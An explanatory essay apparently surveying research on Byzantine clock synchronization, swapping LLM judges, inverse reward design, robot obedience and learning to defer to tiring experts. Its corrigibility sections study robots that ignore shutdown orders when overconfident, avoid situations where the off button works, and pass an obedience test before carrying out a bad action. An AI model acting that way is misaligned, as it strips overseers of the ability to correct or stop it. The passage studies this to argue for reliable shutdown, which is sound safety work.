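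Three clocks aren't enough if one of them can fail by showing different times to the other two. Suppose clocks A and B work, but B is 10 milliseconds ahead of A. Clock C shows A a time 10 milliseconds behind A's own, and shows B a time 10 milliseconds ahead of B's. If each working clock adopts the middle of the three times it reads, A and B both keep their own time. C can continue this indefinitely, so A and B may never synchronize, even as they drift further apart.

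Exchanging reports doesn't solve the problem. B can report to A what C showed B, but C can send A a different account. A then has two conflicting reports and can't tell which is false.

With a fourth clock, D, which works and is 5 milliseconds ahead of A, each working clock can ignore the earliest and latest of the four times and average the other two. In milliseconds from A's original time, A's readings are −10, 0, 5 and 10, so it moves to 2.5, while B's are 0, 5, 10 and 20, so it moves to 7.5. The gap between them shrinks from 10 to 5 milliseconds. C can no longer prevent this, because any time it shows is either ignored or lies between the times of two working clocks.

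In general, tolerating f clocks that fail arbitrarily takes at least 3f + 1 clocks. Two of Lamport and Melliar-Smith's methods work as long as fewer than a third of the clocks are faulty. Dolev, Halpern and Strong proved in *On the possibility and impossibility of achieving clock synchronization* (1986) that, without authentication, no method can tolerate a third or more faulty clocks if the clocks must also keep advancing at roughly the rate of real time. With digital signatures, B can forward C's signed message to A, and A can detect that C gave two different times. Lamport and Melliar-Smith's third method uses signatures and therefore needs only a majority of working clocks.

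These methods keep the working clocks close to each other, but don't by themselves keep them close to UTC. The user also has to choose a large enough f. For about four hours in January 2016, all 15 satellites were sending the faulty correction at once because of a single mistake on the ground. Anyone who had assumed that satellites fail independently would have thought this practically impossible.

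### Replacing an AI judge

A developer who uses another company's model as a judge may have to accept a new version when the company retires the old one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examines how such a replacement affects the results. If the same answers receive different scores, the new judge may be more accurate, it may have different biases, or the software that reads its verdicts may handle them differently.

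Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as judges, using sets of answers with human judgements. On three sets where the judge picks the better of two answers, they compared neighbouring versions 18 times. Only two comparisons showed a clear improvement after correction for multiple testing, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, that step raised accuracy from 46.3 to 61.7 per cent. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

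Similar accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If each is right on 85 per cent of pairs but they err on different pairs, they disagree on 30 per cent. Replacing one judge with the other can then change a chatbot's score, even though the chatbot and the accuracy of the judging stay the same.

More accurate judges tended to be less biased, but they still showed some bias. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32 per cent of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers swapped places, and MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7 per cent. *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds that the bias towards long answers varies between model families, so a correction developed for one company's judge may not suit another's.

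Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped little, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3 per cent with one vote to 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. None of these judges is among the strongest current models, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

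Developers can avoid many unexplained changes by pinning the judge, which means using one fixed version of the model and its instructions. The instructions matter as much as the model. In one comparison, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports average scores of 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 for the same eight outputs under three versions of a judge's instructions. It recommends pinning both the model and the instructions, and never combining scores from different versions.

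A judge pinned to one version can still be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers. Two that were already in commercial use gave almost the same results when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but were severely biased by the order of the answers. Pinning also works only while the provider keeps the old version available.

When a developer has to replace a judge, they can run the old and new judges on the same answers for a while, including an anchor set, and report how far the scores differ. Similarly, the BIPM publishes the size and date of each adjustment for the kilogram so that laboratories can convert their old values.

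### A stated goal as evidence

The references so far have been measurements or judgements, but a person can also supply a goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its stated goal as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as the definition of it.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests her reward function on maps with grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice had not thought about. If it takes her reward function literally, it may drive through the lava because there is no penalty for doing so.

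Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that Alice chose a reward function that worked well on her own maps:

probability of the stated goal, given the true goal ∝ exp(β × average true value of the behaviour it produces on the training maps)

where β expresses how good Alice is at designing goals. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated goal to the probable true ones. Her penalty for grass affected the robot's route during her tests, so it says a lot about what she wanted. Her zero penalty for lava affected nothing, because her maps had no lava. The robot therefore gives the stated goal a lot of weight in familiar conditions and little in new ones.

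The robot still has to decide how to act under uncertainty. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that crossing a patch of lava loses 10 points, and that otherwise crossing loses nothing. A shortcut across one patch saves time worth 3 points. On average the shortcut is worth 3 − 1 = 2 points, so a robot that maximizes the average would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst of the probable goals. Under that goal, the lava penalty applies and the shortcut is worth 3 − 10 = −7 points, so the robot goes round.

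In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the goal literally. In one version, two sensors always gave matching readings during training, but only one of them mistook lava for the target. The robot chose a target that both sensors detected. The method also helped when the robot had only raw observations and no lava detector, but it worked less well when Alice had defined her goal using a classifier trained only on the familiar types of ground.

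A robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also needs the true goal, or something close to it, to be among the goals the robot considers, and its model of Alice's mistakes doesn't include systematic bias. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting designers write a separate goal for each environment and treating all of them as evidence about one true goal.

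### Obeying a fallible human

An order can also be mistaken. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers what a person wants from their past orders and acts on it. In their model, the person usually gives good orders but sometimes errs, and worse mistakes are less likely. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never makes a mistake.

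The proof depends heavily on that condition. Suppose someone orders coffee on 80 per cent of days and tea on the rest. If they always want coffee and sometimes press the wrong button, a robot that serves coffee every day is always right, while an obedient robot is right 80 per cent of the time. But if they order tea only when a sore throat makes them want it, the obedient robot is always right and the other is right 80 per cent of the time. The orders are the same in both cases, so a robot that doesn't take sore throats into account can't tell whether an order for tea is a mistake.

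Milli and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. When a robot's model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the one that always obeyed. They conclude that a model that is too complex is safer than one that is too simple.

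Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and calculates, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had it seen only that order. A robot that uses their preferred method of inference should almost always have obeyed, because a single order usually makes sense under some set of preferences. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The researchers want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough.

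### When a wrong model removes the reason to defer

A shutdown order shows why the model's accuracy matters. Suppose a robot's plan is worth either +10 or −20 to a person who judges correctly whether plans are good or bad 90 per cent of the time. If the robot initially estimates a 30 per cent chance that the plan is bad, an order to stop raises that estimate to 79 per cent. The plan is then worth about −14 on average, so the robot should stop. If the initial estimate is 1 per cent, the same order raises it only to 8 per cent, and the plan still appears to be worth +7.5 on average. An overconfident robot will therefore ignore the order. Its overconfidence is the same mistake as understating P in the weighting rule.

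*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that the robot can also have good reason to ignore an order if the person often makes mistakes. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind will follow orders to shut down under certain conditions, including that the person never gives such an order needlessly and that the robot knows what the person has observed.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can remove a robot's reason to obey. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and depends on what the person wants. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one case in ten, the programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and always takes it.

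The error and the bad value of θ occur together 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points. Since the person can never gain more than 2 points, they lose on average whatever orders they give. A shutdown order worth 0 points doesn't help, because under the faulty formula no value of θ makes shutting down the best choice.

If the programmer instead builds in shutdown as a fixed response, the person can order the safe action and switch the robot off if it does anything else, gaining 0.9 points on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the button works if it can. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down and achieves nothing. If the reward only compensates the robot for what it loses by shutting down, the outcome depends on whether the robot loses slightly more or slightly less than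 it gains by avoiding the button.

Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test. If a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, the robot can predict the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, pass the test, and then always carry out the bad one. Carey wants shutdown to depend on a small, separately verified part of the system that works even if the rest is faulty, and that the system has no incentive to remove.

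A system has the strongest reason to infer what people meant when the main risk is human error, as in Milli and colleagues' example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control. When the main risk is an error in the system, the case for following the order as given is strongest, because the system would use the same faulty model to judge the order. A shutdown button exists for that situation, so making it depend on the system's own inference is hard to justify. This doesn't settle how the system should treat other instructions, and even stopping can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

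*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) takes a position between the two. It would let a machine object to an order for good reasons, but the person who gave the order must be able to override the objection. This would protect people from many of their own mistakes, though a child who insisted could still override the machine. The arguments on both sides rest on simple models and small simulations, which show what can go wrong but not how often it would in current AI systems.

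### Experts whose reliability drifts

A person's reliability can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A system that passes difficult cases to such an expert should pass on fewer as the expert tires.

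The basic rule is to defer to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the system's own best answer. Earlier systems usually treated the expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues let it vary, using a neural network that takes into account the expert's results on earlier cases.

They tested the method on photographs, chest X-rays and abusive posts, mostly with simulated experts. For the photographs, the simulated experts' accuracy varied over time as that of three real annotators had. The method was more accurate than a system that ignored time, by 93.7 to 90.4 per cent with one annotator, 93.7 to 91.5 with another and 94.8 to 93.9 with the third. The gains were similar when they used the annotators' real answers, although with only 200 answers each, the smallest gain could be due to chance. For the X-rays, they exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the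 methods easier to compare, so the gain there is a poor guide to its size in a hospital.

Most of the improvement on the photographs came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue in advance. Without any feedback on the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

The system can measure the expert's accuracy only on the cases it passes on, so it may not detect when a tired expert recovers. Suppose the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the expert's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 per cent before lunch. If the system stops deferring and the expert is back at 95 per cent in the afternoon, accuracy is 5 percentage points lower than it could have been on the cases the system would otherwise have passed on. Passing on one case in twenty during the bad period would lower accuracy by only half a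 percentage point and would reveal the recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally in this way.

The feedback also requires someone to find out later whether the expert was right. That is possible for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm, but harder for an order that depends on what a person wants. If the system wrongly concludes that the expert has become unreliable, it will take over more cases and leave fewer for people to check. Mou and colleagues therefore say that experts should still be able to override it.
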